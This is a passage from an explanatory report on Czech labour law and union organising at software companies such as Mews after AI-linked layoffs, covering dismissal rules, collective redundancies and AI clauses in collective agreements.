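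Müllerová makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that a company need only disguise one of the features skilfully. She warned that applicants in IT may soon have to choose between working as contractors and "not working at all", and said the ICT Union was "unequivocally against" loosening the definition. In her view, IT work already borders on the *švarcsystém*. The ministry replies that essentially the same people would count as employees, and that the amendment only corrects an overly broad interpretation by the courts.

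Domácí Politika's *Odbory spouštějí kampaň Nechci IČO proti Juchelkově definici práce* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation PAQ Research that about 61,000 self-employed people, or 6%, now meet the legal definition of dependent work, and that the proposal would reduce the number to about 8,000. The estimate supports the unions and contradicts the ministry's claim that little would change, but it covers all trades and doesn't show how many of those people are programmers.

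The union confederation ČMKOS calculated that the state would lose 24 billion crowns a year if companies turned 100,000 employees into contractors, and 120 billion if they turned half a million. These figures call for caution because ČMKOS describes them as model calculations, not forecasts.

#### Where the proposal stands

The lower house passed the amendment at first reading on 20 October. Six days later, on the day the ICT Union announced the Mews branch, ČMKOS launched a campaign called *Nechci IČO* ("I don't want to be a contractor") to persuade parliament to drop the new definition altogether. Novinky's *Nechci IČO. Odbory zahájily kampaň proti změně zákoníku práce* (2026) reports that ČMKOS threatened further steps if the campaign failed. Nothing suggests that the two announcements were connected.

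On 11 November the social policy committee voted nine to seven against recommending the amendment, with only members of the governing party ANO in favour. All 31 unions in ČMKOS agreed on 24 November to oppose it together and to prepare protests if politicians go ahead with it. They cite a poll they commissioned from NMS Market Research, in which 15% of people supported the new definition and 43% opposed it. As of 25 November the full house had not yet decided.

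The outcome matters to workplace unions such as the one at Mews because they bargain for employees. The ICT Union accepts contractors as members, but if companies replace employees with contractors, a collective agreement will protect fewer of the people who do the work. Vlková writes that couriers and taxi drivers who work through digital platforms are also trying to improve their conditions, but that their self-employed status has so far prevented it.

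## What can a Czech union do when an employer cuts jobs?

A union in Czechia can make an employer explain and discuss job cuts before dismissing anyone, but it cannot veto them. Its consent matters mainly when the employer wants to dismiss a union official. Contractors get almost none of this protection.

Most of the rules are in the Labour Code, *Zákon č. 262/2006 Sb., zákoník práce* (labour ministry, MPSV, 2006). Parliament amended several of them from June 2025 through *Zákon č. 120/2025 Sb* (Sbírka zákonů, 2025). A separate law, *Zákon č. 2/1991 Sb., o kolektivním vyjednávání* (MPSV, 1991), covers collective bargaining.

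### How a union gains rights at a company

Under Section 286 of the Labour Code, a union can act at a company of any size once three of its members have employment contracts there and its own statutes allow it to. The union's rights begin the day after it tells the employer that it meets these conditions. Until the end of 2011, a single member was enough, according to EPRAVO.CZ's *Povinnost zaměstnavatele projednat s odbory rozvázání pracovního poměru*.

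Only people in a regular employment relationship count, so contractors don't. MPSV's *Spolupráce s odborovou organizací* excludes people who work under the lighter agreements that Czech employers use for short-term and part-time jobs.

An employer may want proof of union membership, but Section 316 forbids it to ask employees whether they belong to a union. Disputes over this can last for years. EPRAVO.CZ's *Odbory* describes a case in which the metalworkers' union KOVO told an employer in autumn 2017 that it was active there. The employer expressed doubts seven months later, the union sued, and the employer lost its final appeal after June 2022.

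Since June 2025 a union has had to prove on request that it has three members. If it cannot prove this any other way, it must cooperate with a notary whom the employer hires and pays. The notary certifies that the union meets the condition, so the union does not have to give management a list of names.

In *Trade Unions in the Czech Republic*, Tomšej objects that three employees can create a powerful body that bargains for everyone, even if the majority disagrees with them. Romania requires a union to represent a certain percentage of the workforce, and Tomšej thinks a stricter Czech rule would be justified. The low threshold helps a new branch such as the one at Mews, which can have full legal rights even with few members.

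#### Unions and works councils

Czech employees can also elect a works council, a body of three to fifteen colleagues who serve for three years. It is harder to set up than a union and has fewer powers.

| | Union | Works council |
|---|---|---|
| What employees need to set it up | Three members with employment contracts | Signatures from a third of employees, then an election in which at least half of those able to attend vote |
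| Information and consultation on collective redundancies | Yes | Yes |
| Consultation on each individual dismissal | Yes | No |
| Consent to the dismissal of its own officials | Yes | No |
| Right to negotiate a collective agreement | Yes | No |

Employees at a company of 300 need 100 signatures before they can elect a works council. This requirement may help explain why works councils are very rare, according to Eurofound's *Working life country profile for Czechia*.

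A union also has rights when nobody is losing a job. Section 287 requires the employer to inform the union about average pay, broken down by occupation, and to consult it on workloads, the pace of work, training, employee evaluation and changes in how work is organised. If a company replaces handovers between specialists with small teams that use AI agents, it should discuss this with the union even if it cuts no jobs.

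### From the decision to the last day of work

An employer needs a lawful reason to dismiss someone. Section 52(c) allows it to dismiss employees who have become redundant because it has decided to change its tasks or technical equipment, cut staff to work more efficiently, or reorganise in another way. Valtr's explanation for the July cuts easily fits this provision, as would overlap after acquisitions. Critics sometimes accuse companies of AI washing, which means citing AI as the reason for cuts that have other causes. Under Czech law, this makes little difference if the real cause is also permitted.

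Pavlík's *Collective Redundancies in the Czech Republic*, a guide for the law firm ARROWS, explains that courts check whether a reorganisation actually made the particular employee redundant. They do not normally review whether the reorganisation was wise, so a programmer who argues only that AI cannot do her job will probably lose. She has a better case if the company made its decision after giving her notice, or promptly hired someone else for the same work. Pavlík also advises the Czech subsidiaries of international groups to adopt their own formal decision, so a founder's announcement on LinkedIn would probably not be enough.

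If a union operates at the company, Section 61 requires the employer to discuss each dismissal with it beforehand, whether or not the employee is a member. The discussion should be a real exchange of views aimed at agreement. Tomšej writes that in practice the union can change the employer's mind only by persuasion, so it needs to hear about the plan while there is still time to change it. The Code sets no minimum number of days for this advance discussion in an ordinary dismissal. If an employee leaves by mutual agreement, the employer only has to inform the union.

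An employer generally cannot give notice to employees while they are pregnant, on parental leave or temporarily unable to work because of illness. This protection applies when a company abolishes individual jobs, but not when it closes down or closes the part where the employee works.

The notice period is at least two months and starts on the day the employee receives the notice. Before June 2025, it started on the first day of the following month. Svoboda's *K výpovědní době* gives the example of an employee who receives notice on 10 July. The job would have ended on 30 September under the old rule, but now ends on 10 September.

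Section 67 also guarantees severance pay. The minimum is one month's average earnings for employees with less than a year of service, two months' for those with one to two years and three months' after that. A senior developer on the average pay in the StartupJobs survey would get about 314,000 crowns after two years. Employees who leave by agreement get the same amount if the reason is redundancy, so it helps to have the agreement state that reason. Anyone who returns to the same employer before the period covered by the severance pay ends must repay part of it.

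### When cuts count as a collective redundancy

Under Section 62, the number of dismissals that makes cuts a collective redundancy, with extra duties for the employer, depends on the employer's size:

| Employees | Dismissals within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | The rules do not apply |
| 20 to 100 | At least 10 |
| 101 to 300 | At least 10% of employees |
| More than 300 | At least 30 |

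The 30 days can start on any date, so an employer cannot avoid the rules by splitting its dismissals between the end of one month and the start of the next. According to Pavlík, the employer counts its workforce on the day before it gives the first notice. Dismissals count only if they are for redundancy, closure or relocation. Departures by agreement for the same reasons also count, but only if at least five employees leave after receiving notice. A company that persuades nearly everyone to sign an agreement can therefore dismantle a large team without triggering the rules.

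An invented timetable shows what the extra duties add:

1. On 1 September the employer writes to the union and the regional Labour Office. It explains the reasons, the period in which the dismissals will take place and how it proposes to choose who leaves. It also gives the number and occupations of the people it plans to dismiss, and of its whole workforce. The letter to the union covers severance pay as well.
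2. During September the employer and the union negotiate. The law requires them to seek agreement on avoiding or reducing the cuts and on softening their effects, for example by moving people to other workplaces.
3. On 1 October, after 30 days, the employer can give the first notices.
4. By 1 November it delivers a second report to the Labour Office, with its decision and the results of the talks. The union gets a copy and can send the office its own opinion.
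5. On 1 December the employees' jobs end.

Jobs cannot end until 30 days after the Labour Office receives the second report. If the report arrives on 16 November, the employees stay on the payroll until 16 December, unless they choose to leave earlier. A guide from MPSV (2018) warns that a late report can prolong employment. An employer with hundreds of departing staff has a financial reason to deliver the report on time.

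The first letter could help a union that doubts the employer's explanation, because it would show which occupations the company is cutting and whether, for example, employees' skill with AI affects who stays.

#### Three examples

The reported headcounts at three technology companies lead to different results:

| Company | Employees | Departures | Threshold | Collective redundancy? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
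| SUSE | 181 | 14 | 19 | No |
| Pipedrive | About 40 | The whole office | 10 | Yes, if at least 10 employees receive notice within the same period |
| Canva | About 50 | Most | 10 | Yes, on the same condition |

SUSE had 181 employees, so it would have had to dismiss at least 19 for the cuts to count as a collective dismissal, which starts at 10% of the workforce, and only 14 people left. SUSE still had to discuss each dismissal with the workplace union and consult it on the reorganisation, but it did not have to give the 30-day warning or send reports to the Labour Office.

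Pipedrive's office closure is well above the threshold if the company employs the 40 people who work there. If 35 of them were contractors, however, only five dismissals would count and the rules would not apply. Because the whole office is closing, employees who are ill or on parental leave lose their usual protection from dismissal.

Canva dismissed most of about 50 people. The ICT Union has not announced a branch there. When a company has neither a union nor a works council, Section 62 requires it to give the same written information to each affected employee directly, but the employees have nobody to negotiate for them as a group.

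### What happens if the employer skips consultation?

A dismissal normally stands even if the employer failed to discuss it with the union. Under Section 19 of the Labour Code, a court cannot declare an employer's step invalid for that reason alone. The rule is different where the law requires the union's consent.

Pavlík warns in his introduction that neglecting the duties to the union and the Labour Office can lead to "fines or invalid dismissals". But his detailed account links invalid dismissals to other faults, such as an inadequate reason or discrimination in choosing whom to dismiss. He lists fines and longer employment as the consequences of failing to inform and consult.

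The fines are modest. A company that fails to inform the Labour Office can be fined up to 500,000 crowns, according to ARROWS, and other breaches of labour law can bring fines of up to a million. The smaller sum is less than five months' pay for a senior developer, based on the StartupJobs average. A large company could easily afford it, though a labour inspection during a reorganisation would also take up managers' time.

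Most employers nevertheless seem to comply. Eurofound's commentary on the rules cites a Czech research institute that monitored the press for two years and found no problematic cases. This is weak evidence, because employees who don't know they had a right to information are unlikely to contact a newspaper.

If a dismissal is invalid for another reason, the employer may owe the employee months of pay. She must tell the employer in writing that she insists on keeping her job, and one of them must take the dispute to court within two months of the day the job was supposed to end. If the court finds the dismissal invalid, her employment continues and the employer owes her average earnings from the day she gave it that written statement. If that period is longer than six months, the court can reduce the amount owed for the time beyond six months, for instance because she has found other work.

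### Protection for union officials

An employer must ask the union for consent before dismissing a member of the union's governing body. This protection lasts for the official's term and one year afterwards. Dejmková, writing as a doctoral student in labour law at Masaryk University, says it covers members of the body that can act in the union's name. Ordinary members and activists do not have it.

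The union has 15 days to refuse consent in writing; otherwise, it is treated as having consented. If it refuses, the dismissal is invalid unless a court finds that the employer cannot fairly be expected to keep the person. Suppose a software company abolishes the job of a tester who sits on the union committee, and dismisses her despite the union's refusal. In court, the company would have to show both that her job was gone and that it could not fairly be expected to keep her, because the lawful reason for a dismissal and the fairness of keeping the employee are separate conditions under Section 61.

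This protects the few people management is most likely to identify as organisers. An employer may still be able to dismiss them, and can still offer them money to leave by agreement.

### From a bargaining dispute to a strike

A union starts collective bargaining by sending the employer a draft agreement. The employer must respond within seven working days and negotiate, Tomšej writes, but neither side has to accept the other's terms. If they cannot agree, they go through the following steps:

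- **Mediation.** The two sides choose a mediator, or the labour ministry appoints one if they cannot agree on a person. The mediator proposes a compromise, which either side can reject.
- **Arbitration.** If mediation fails, both sides can ask an arbitrator to decide. According to Masaryk University's law faculty, the arbitrator must stay within the two sides' final proposals, and delivery of the decision concludes the collective agreement. At an ordinary company neither side can force the other into arbitration.
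- **Strike.** After failed mediation the union can hold a vote instead of going to arbitration. At least half of the employees concerned must take part, and two-thirds of the voters must support a strike. The union must then give the employer at least three days' written notice.

In a company with 200 employees concerned, 100 would have to vote and 67 of them would have to vote in favour, so a strike can be lawful with the support of about a third of the staff. Strikers receive no pay, and the employer can challenge the strike in a regional court. Tomšej says strikes are rare and usually end within a few days.

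This procedure is for disputes over a collective agreement, and employees cannot simply use it to stop layoffs. EPRAVO.CZ's *Stávka mimo kolektivní vyjednávání* notes that the Collective Bargaining Act is the only Czech law that sets conditions for strikes, while the constitution guarantees a broader right to strike. It argues that a strike outside collective bargaining can be lawful if employees are protecting specific economic or social rights and have already tried to negotiate. A strike against redundancies might meet those conditions, but the law sets no procedure for one, so the union would take a greater risk. It is safer to bargain for protection before the employer announces cuts.

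### Why contractors fall outside most of this

The rules on dismissal, severance pay and collective redundancies apply to employees. A contractor has a commercial contract, which the client can end on whatever terms the contract allows. The client does not have to consult the union, and contractors do not count towards the three members or the redundancy thresholds. A company with 60 employees and 60 contractors can end all the contractors' contracts in a day without a collective redundancy.

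People on the lighter work agreements are only slightly better off. Unless the parties agree otherwise, either can end the agreement with 15 days' notice and without giving a reason. These workers also have no statutory right to severance pay.

The ICT Union could still help a contractor argue that the work was really employment, in which case the ordinary rules would apply. The proposed definition of dependent work would make that argument harder to win.

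### What the new union at Mews can do

The union has few legal means of reversing the July cuts. Its rights began only after it notified Mews, so Mews did not have to consult it about dismissals before then. Neither side has published the date of the notification.

Mews may still have had other duties in July. If it cut 15% of its Czech staff within 30 days, mostly by giving notice, this was a collective redundancy as long as it had at least 67 Czech employees. It very probably had more, given the importance of its Prague offices. But if the cuts fell more heavily on other countries, Mews might have stayed below the threshold. With 500 Czech employees, for instance, it could have dismissed up to 29 without reaching it.

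If the threshold applied and there was no union or works council yet, Mews had to write to each affected employee at least 30 days before giving notice. The message of 7 July could have been this warning or, if the rules did not apply, the notice itself. The difference affects how long employees had to go to court:

| | Notice on 7 July | Warning on 7 July, notice after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Employee receives notice | 7 July | 6 August |
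| Job ends | 7 September | 6 October |
| Time to sue runs out | Early November | Early December |

These are the earliest dates under the statutory minimum, and individual cases may differ. In both versions, the union announced itself on 26 October, before the deadline, though in the first version employees had less than two weeks left. After the deadline, an employee can no longer contest the dismissal itself. The ICT Union's lawyers could help members check their notices and severance pay.

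The union can do more for those who stayed. Mews must consult the union on workloads and the pace of work, so the union can ask who has taken over the tasks of the people who left. It can also ask how the company expects employment to change, which Section 280 lists as a subject for consultation.

Before another round of cuts, Mews would have to discuss each Czech dismissal with the union. If the round were large enough, Mews would also have to tell the union the reasons, the occupations affected and the selection criteria at least 30 days before giving the first notice. Valtr could still go ahead, but he would first have to give employees a written explanation of why particular jobs were no longer necessary, and they could ask questions about it.

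### EU rules and decisions for the whole group

The Czech rules on collective redundancies implement EU Directive 98/59, as EPRAVO.CZ's *Hromadné propouštění zaměstnanců* notes. The directive applies even if a parent company makes the decision, so a Czech subsidiary cannot excuse itself by saying that headquarters abroad ordered the cuts. Directive 2002/14 also gives employees at larger companies a general right to be informed and consulted about important changes at work.

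These rights still apply country by country, while Mews plans its cuts for the whole group. A European Works Council could partly address this mismatch, since a multinational company uses it to inform and consult employees from several countries together, but it has no veto either.

Under Section 288, a group qualifies if it has at least 1,000 employees in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, including at least 150 in each of two countries. If Mews has hired nobody since the cuts, it has about 1,150 employees worldwide, and about 87% of them would have to work in the area for the group to qualify. That is possible but doubtful, because Mews has staff on several continents.

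The calculation uses the average number of employees over the previous two years, so the July cuts alone do not determine whether Mews employees qualify. Mews must give employees or their representatives the figures they need to check. If they qualify, 100 employees from at least two countries, or their representatives, can request negotiations. If the group's central management is in the Netherlands, Dutch law would govern most of the process, but the same EU thresholds would apply. The union aims to stay in touch with colleagues abroad, which would help it collect the signatures.

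The EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform affected employees and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, monitor performance or help decide whom to promote or dismiss. An AI agent that writes code is not high-risk merely because it makes a programmer's job unnecessary. The duty would be relevant if Mews used AI to choose whom to dismiss, but nothing suggests that it did so in July.

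The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a union may not be able to rely on them until then. Section 287 of the Labour Code already gives unions the right to be consulted when an employer changes how it organises work or evaluates employees, whether or not AI is involved.

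## What could a collective agreement give Mews employees?

Higher severance pay is the most realistic gain. The ICT Union has announced two collective agreements so far, at Moravia IT and Microsoft, and the Microsoft agreement raised severance significantly. Unions abroad have also negotiated clauses on AI. Most of these require the employer to discuss the effects of a new tool, and only a few forbid the employer to dismiss people because of it.

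### The agreements at Moravia IT and Microsoft

Employees at Moravia IT's Brno branch founded their union in October 2023 and had a collective agreement by February 2025. It was the first at any of the ICT Union's workplaces, according to the ICT Union's announcement, *Trade union at Moravia IT's Brno branch successfully signs collective agreement*. The announcement lists stronger protection of employees' rights, regular talks with management and "additional benefits beyond legal requirements". It gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell what the agreement is worth to an employee. One member said the agreement had come sooner than she expected, and that the union could negotiate better benefits as more colleagues joined.

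The union gave more detail about Microsoft. The main gains listed in ICT Union's *Microsoft workers union successfully negotiated a collective bargaining agreement* are:

- significantly higher severance pay;
- contributions to employees' pensions;
- more channels in which the union can share information;
- rules and deadlines for communication between management and the union;
- information about the union for new employees, including sessions that its representatives lead.

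The last three mainly help the union itself, which will shrink if it cannot reach new employees.

Müllerová adds that the higher severance also covers people whom Microsoft made redundant in July and August 2026, before the two sides signed the agreement. This precedent is unlikely to help the people Mews dismissed in July, since many of them had probably left before the union there announced itself. It would help employees if Mews cut more jobs while negotiating with the union.

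The Microsoft agreement also repeats many rights that employees already have under the Labour Code. This gives those who don't speak Czech a clear account of their rights in English, and it protects everyone if parliament later weakens the law. Parliament might do so, since the government's economic advisers have proposed letting employers dismiss people without giving a reason. The ICT Union opposed that proposal in March 2024.

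The union does not mention AI or a pay rise in either announcement. Both are summaries, and the contracts may contain more, but the union would have had little reason to leave out a general pay rise. It would probably have mentioned a clause on AI too, given how much the ICT Union's leaders have said about the subject.

The union has not published the new severance amounts either. As a hypothetical example, if Mews agreed to pay two months' earnings on top of the statutory minimum, a senior developer earning the StartupJobs average would receive about 209,000 crowns ($10,000) more. Dismissing 50 such developers would cost Mews an extra 10 million crowns, which it would recover after two months of not paying their salaries. The cost would hardly deter a company that raised $300 million in January from making layoffs, but the agreement would give each developer two more months' pay while looking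 for work.

### How long would it take?

Other unions at technology companies took one to three years to get a first contract. The table shows when the Mews union would get one at that pace, counting from its announcement on 26 October 2026.

| Workplace | Starting point | Agreement | Months | Same pace at Mews |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Moravia IT, Brno | Union founded, October 2023 | February 2025 | 16 | February 2028 |
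| Microsoft, Czechia | Union announced, July 2024 | August 2026 | 25 | November 2028 |
| ZeniMax testers, US | Union formed, January 2023 | June 2025 | 29 | March 2029 |

Bargaining at Microsoft took nine months, by Müllerová's count, but the union had been public for well over a year before it gave the company a draft at the end of 2025. The union spent much of that time preparing. The Mews union may be able to prepare faster because the ICT Union now has two signed agreements to work from. If Mews employees presented a draft in January 2027 and bargained for nine months, they would have an agreement in October 2027.

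But Microsoft may have been an easier employer to bargain with. Microsoft (2022) adopted company-wide principles for dealing with employees who organise, more than two years before its Czech union went public. Valtr's reply to the Mews union was friendly, but it is not a policy like Microsoft's. The Microsoft union also belongs to the company's European Works Council, and Mews may be too small to need one.

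Even with these principles, Microsoft has not always settled quickly. It began negotiating with testers at the game studio Blizzard in May 2023, but they ratified a contract only in January 2026, according to CWA District 6's *Blizzard Quality Assurance Workers Ratify Video Game Union Contract With Microsoft* (2026). Highly paid programmers don't necessarily get a contract faster. Engineers, designers and analysts at the New York Times ratified their first contract in December 2024, after what Times Tech Guild's *Let's build the future of journalism together* describes as three years of delay by management. They had gone on strike in the week of the American election, and NewsGuild of New York (2024) announced a tentative deal just over a month later.

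One of the guild's main gains, which the strike may have helped secure, was "just cause", a rule that an employer needs a good reason to dismiss someone. Czech law already gives employees a version of this. A collective agreement at Mews would therefore start from stronger legal protections than an American one, so a list of American victories overstates what employees in Prague could still gain.

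### Talks about AI at Microsoft's game studios

Microsoft has accepted clauses on AI in talks with the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents employees at several of its US game studios. It first agreed to one in December 2023, in talks covering a few hundred staff at ZeniMax, as Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Agrees to Union Contract Terms Governing Its Use of AI* (2023) reported. The resulting contract took effect a year and a half later and runs until April 2028.

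The AI article in CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025) requires the employer to "provide notice to the Union and, upon request, bargain the impacts" when AI or other automation may affect employees' work. The article opens with Microsoft's own principles, such as fairness and transparency, but these are too general to settle a dispute about someone's job. It does not require retraining, severance pay or the union's consent.

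The union can negotiate over a new tool's "impacts" on testers, but ZeniMax decides whether to use the tool. Elsewhere in the contract, the company keeps the right to choose its working methods and to "abolish positions", and it generally has no duty to bargain over such decisions. The contract also bans strikes while it is in force, so the testers cannot stop work if they dislike the company's answer.

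If Mews had been under the same duty at the start of 2026, it would have had to notify the union when it began expecting staff to build AI agents, about six months before the layoffs. The union could have asked Mews to train the people who coordinated work to do the new product-builder jobs, or to pay them more severance if that failed. Mews could still have refused after negotiating and cut the same jobs in July. Czech law already requires consultation on changes to how work is organised, but an explicit clause would make it harder for Mews to argue that new software is merely a tool and that the duty to consult begins only when jobs are cut.

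Nearly 1,900 employees at Blizzard ratified a contract in September 2026, after more than two years of bargaining. It includes software engineers, while the ZeniMax contract covers only testers. *Blizzard Workers Ratify Union Contract With Microsoft* (Valentine, 2026) reports that the company must bargain over the impacts of AI before introducing any that would materially affect union employees' work. The contract also calls for "appropriate human control and review" of work done with AI.

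CWA describes this more broadly, as a duty to bargain over the "usage" of AI. Valentine's narrower description is probably safer to rely on, since it matches the wording of the ZeniMax contract. Blizzard's clause is stricter about timing because it requires the talks to come first. But it covers only material effects, while ZeniMax's applies whenever AI "may impact" the work. A union at Mews would ideally want ZeniMax's low threshold and Blizzard's timing.

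The length of these contracts is another problem. Blizzard's will last four or five years, depending on the group of employees, and nobody can now list the AI tools a software company will use in 2030. A general duty to negotiate will stay useful longer than rules for particular products, but the two sides will have to argue each time about whether the effects are large enough to require negotiation.

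### Money, time and a way back

The layoff rules in the American contracts do more for employees than the AI articles, but Czech law already provides much of what they offer. ZeniMax must give 60 days' notice of layoffs, about the same as the Czech notice period. Its severance pay is one week's wages for every six months of service, with a minimum of four weeks and a maximum of 39. A tester would need six and a half years at the company to get 13 weeks' pay, roughly what Czech law guarantees after two years.

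ZeniMax can also offer employees money to leave voluntarily, normally no more than once a year. Those who accept get two weeks' pay for every six months of service, twice the rate for people the company lays off, and at least eight weeks' pay. If ZeniMax rejects a valid application and then cuts that person's job within a year, it must pay the higher amount. A similar offer could appeal to Mews employees who want to leave anyway, and each volunteer may spare a colleague who wants to stay. Mews would have to be careful about which applications it accepted, since people who can easily find another job are the most likely to volunteer.

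A right to return would be more novel. ZeniMax must check a list of people it has laid off before hiring outsiders, but it does not have to hire anyone from the list. CWA says laid-off workers at Blizzard have a right to return to open positions in any of the company's union-represented groups for 14 months after the layoff announcement. Under a rule like Blizzard's, some of those leaving Mews could have claimed jobs it was advertising in July, and the company would have found it harder to dismiss experienced staff and later advertise similar roles.

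Retraining could help people before they lose their jobs. The collective agreement at Microsoft Romania, signed in 2025, covers more than 1,500 employees for two years, according to UNI Global Union's *Microsoft Romania signs first-ever collective labour agreement, securing worker protections* (2025). The agreement includes "a professional training and reskilling plan" and quarterly meetings between the union and management, UNI Europa reports. Mews already trains its staff in AI. The union could try to make this training an obligation, for example by asking for paid training time and a chance to apply for new roles before the company fills them from outside.

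All these terms make dismissal slower or more expensive, or soften its effects, but none prevents it. In July 2026 Microsoft's gaming division announced 3,200 job cuts, which affected hundreds of CWA members, and the union responded with rallies. Blizzard's employees were still bargaining at the time, so their contract was not yet in force. Its terms suggest that it would have given them more money and a better chance of returning, but Microsoft could still have cut their jobs.

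### Clauses that forbid layoffs

A few American unions have won contracts that prohibit layoffs caused by AI. Eastern Illinois University agreed in 2026 that it would not lay off employees the union represents "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools". The American Federation of Teachers lists this among its recent contract wins (AFT, 2026). The university also promised that generative AI would support employees' expertise and not replace it.

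The clause's weak point is the phrase "direct result". If Mews had signed the same clause before July, Valtr's public explanation that AI had made roles obsolete would have been strong evidence for the employees. But a careful employer would next time attribute its cuts to simplifying management or removing overlap after acquisitions. The clause would give employers a reason to hide AI's role in layoffs, the reverse of AI washing. To enforce it, a union would need internal information about why each job was cut.

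Solid State Books, a bookshop in Washington, accepted firmer wording in October 2026, in a contract that covers seven people. AI may enhance employees' work there but cannot "replace or displace human labor", according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. A bookshop gives up little by making that promise, but Mews would have to give up part of the strategy it has presented to investors.

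| Agreement | Main duty | Effect on dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| ZeniMax, 2025 | Notice of AI that may affect work, and talks on request | Slower and more expensive, under separate rules on layoffs |
| Blizzard, 2026 | Talks before introducing AI that materially affects work | Slower and more expensive, with a right to return for 14 months |
| Microsoft Romania, 2025 | A training and reskilling plan | No direct effect |
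| Eastern Illinois University, 2026 | AI must support expertise, not replace it | Forbids layoffs that result directly from generative AI |
| Solid State Books, 2026 | AI may only enhance employees' work | Forbids replacing people with AI |

None of these clauses requires a union's consent to a new tool. In Germany, however, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, under Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Many AI systems record what their users do, so German companies often negotiate works agreements before introducing them. But in January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT, because the employees used private accounts whose data the employer could not see. The rule is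 also meant to protect employees from surveillance, so it does not let a works council block a tool merely because the tool makes jobs unnecessary.

A consent clause at Mews would be harder to enforce. Czech law protects only consent that the law itself requires, so a court might uphold a dismissal even if Mews had broken a promise in the agreement. Terms that give each employee a specific sum or a longer notice period would be easier to enforce.

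The ZeniMax contract also lets the company outsource testers' work, provided this does not directly lead to layoffs or shorter hours for the testers. A similar rule would suit Mews, since contractors are cheaper and programmers in Czechia have good reason to want this protection. It would also be easier to prove that a contractor has taken over someone's job than that an AI agent has.

### What happens when employees have a voice

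Employers' main objection is that bargaining delays changes a company has to make quickly. Valtr has not made this argument about the union, but he justified the July cuts partly by the danger of waiting. Software teams may also try several new AI tools in a month, and it would be absurd to negotiate over each one. In Ontario, public-sector unions are asking for AI clauses, but an arbitration ruling shows that employers oppose them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

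Supporters of bargaining reply that employees know where a tool fails and which parts of a job the process charts leave out, so asking them early prevents expensive mistakes. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs. The institute campaigns for stronger unions, but some large employers have also accepted the idea. The American health-care group Kaiser Permanente agreed with an alliance of its unions to include workers' views in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*.

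Economists have tested both arguments on older forms of employee representation. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021), in *Voice at Work*, studied a Finnish law that, from 1991, gave employees at companies with at least 150 staff the right to representation on company boards. They compared changes at companies above and below the threshold. Representation had no measurable effect on how often employees left voluntarily. At most, it slightly improved job security, health and wages. Companies' productivity, investment per worker and chances of survival also rose slightly. A 2008 reform of shop-floor representation, which is closer to what a workplace union does, had similarly small effects.

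Representation did not hold Finnish companies back, but it did not save many jobs either. In interviews and surveys, the people involved described it more as a way to share information than as a source of power. However, most Finnish employees already had unions and collective agreements, so a few seats on a board added little. A first agreement at a Czech company with no history of bargaining could make more of a difference.

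German evidence is more directly relevant to the fear that employees will obstruct investment. Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform then removed this duty for many newly founded companies but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies founded shortly before and after the change. Those with employees on the board had more capital, in total and per worker, and outsourced less. They did not pay higher wages for comparable work, and the study found no clear effect on profits.

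*Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2021) used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analysis software, even after allowing for differences such as size and industry. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may be more likely both to invest in technology and to have representatives. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that representation generally keeps new technology out.

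None of these studies covers generative AI, which companies can introduce in days without buying machinery. A team that switches coding agents over a weekend has no time to consult, unlike a factory that spends a year planning a robot line. But Mews could have held talks during its months of preparation without postponing anything. The objection is stronger against a clause that requires notice of every tool than against one limited to changes in people's jobs, so Blizzard's "material" threshold is a sensible compromise.

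The most worrying evidence for the union suggests that companies may move work away from sites that unionise. Wang and Young (2022), in *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, followed American workplaces after employees voted on whether to unionise. Those that unionised went on to employ fewer people and were more likely to close. Among manufacturers, the effect was larger at companies with several sites, which moved production from the unionised site to others.

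American employers often fight unions much harder than Valtr has so far, and Mews would have little reason to avoid a Czech branch unless it won costly terms. But Mews has offices in several countries, and software work is easier to move than a factory. If the union won expensive protection in Prague alone, Mews could hire elsewhere and not replace Czech employees who left. The union could seek a ban on layoffs through contracting out, like the one at ZeniMax. If the ban also covered work that Mews moves to its own foreign offices, it might protect Czech jobs better than a clause about AI.

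## Did employees at other technology companies in Czechia follow?

Employees at Pipedrive formed a union within two weeks of the announcement at Mews, but the ICT Union had not announced any other new branches by 28 November. SUSE employees already had a union when the company cut jobs in November. Nobody appears to have formed one at Canva, which dismissed most of its Prague staff.

### Was the forecast right?

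The ICT Union announced its Pipedrive branch on 8 November, the day before Vlková reported that more technology firms would follow Mews. The newspaper's information may have concerned Pipedrive, in which case the forecast had already come true. If it concerned other companies, none had appeared on the ICT Union's *Statements* page nineteen days after the report, and Pipedrive was still the newest workplace there.

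Too little time has passed to call the forecast wrong. From April 2024 to October 2026 the ICT Union announced a branch at a new workplace every six to ten months, so the thirteen-day gap between Mews and Pipedrive was unusually short. A branch can also exist for some time before the public hears of it.

It is also uncertain whether the Pipedrive employees were following the example of Mews. Lupa.cz covered the Mews union on 29 October, the day news of Pipedrive's cuts came out. According to the ICT Union, the Pipedrive employees organised in response to the layoffs. Reports about Mews may have shown them whom to contact, but the layoffs were reason enough to organise. Sedlák's *Trh s AI má další oběť* likewise describes new unions as a reaction to the layoffs now "rolling" through the Czech software market.

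### Pipedrive: a union for an office that is closing

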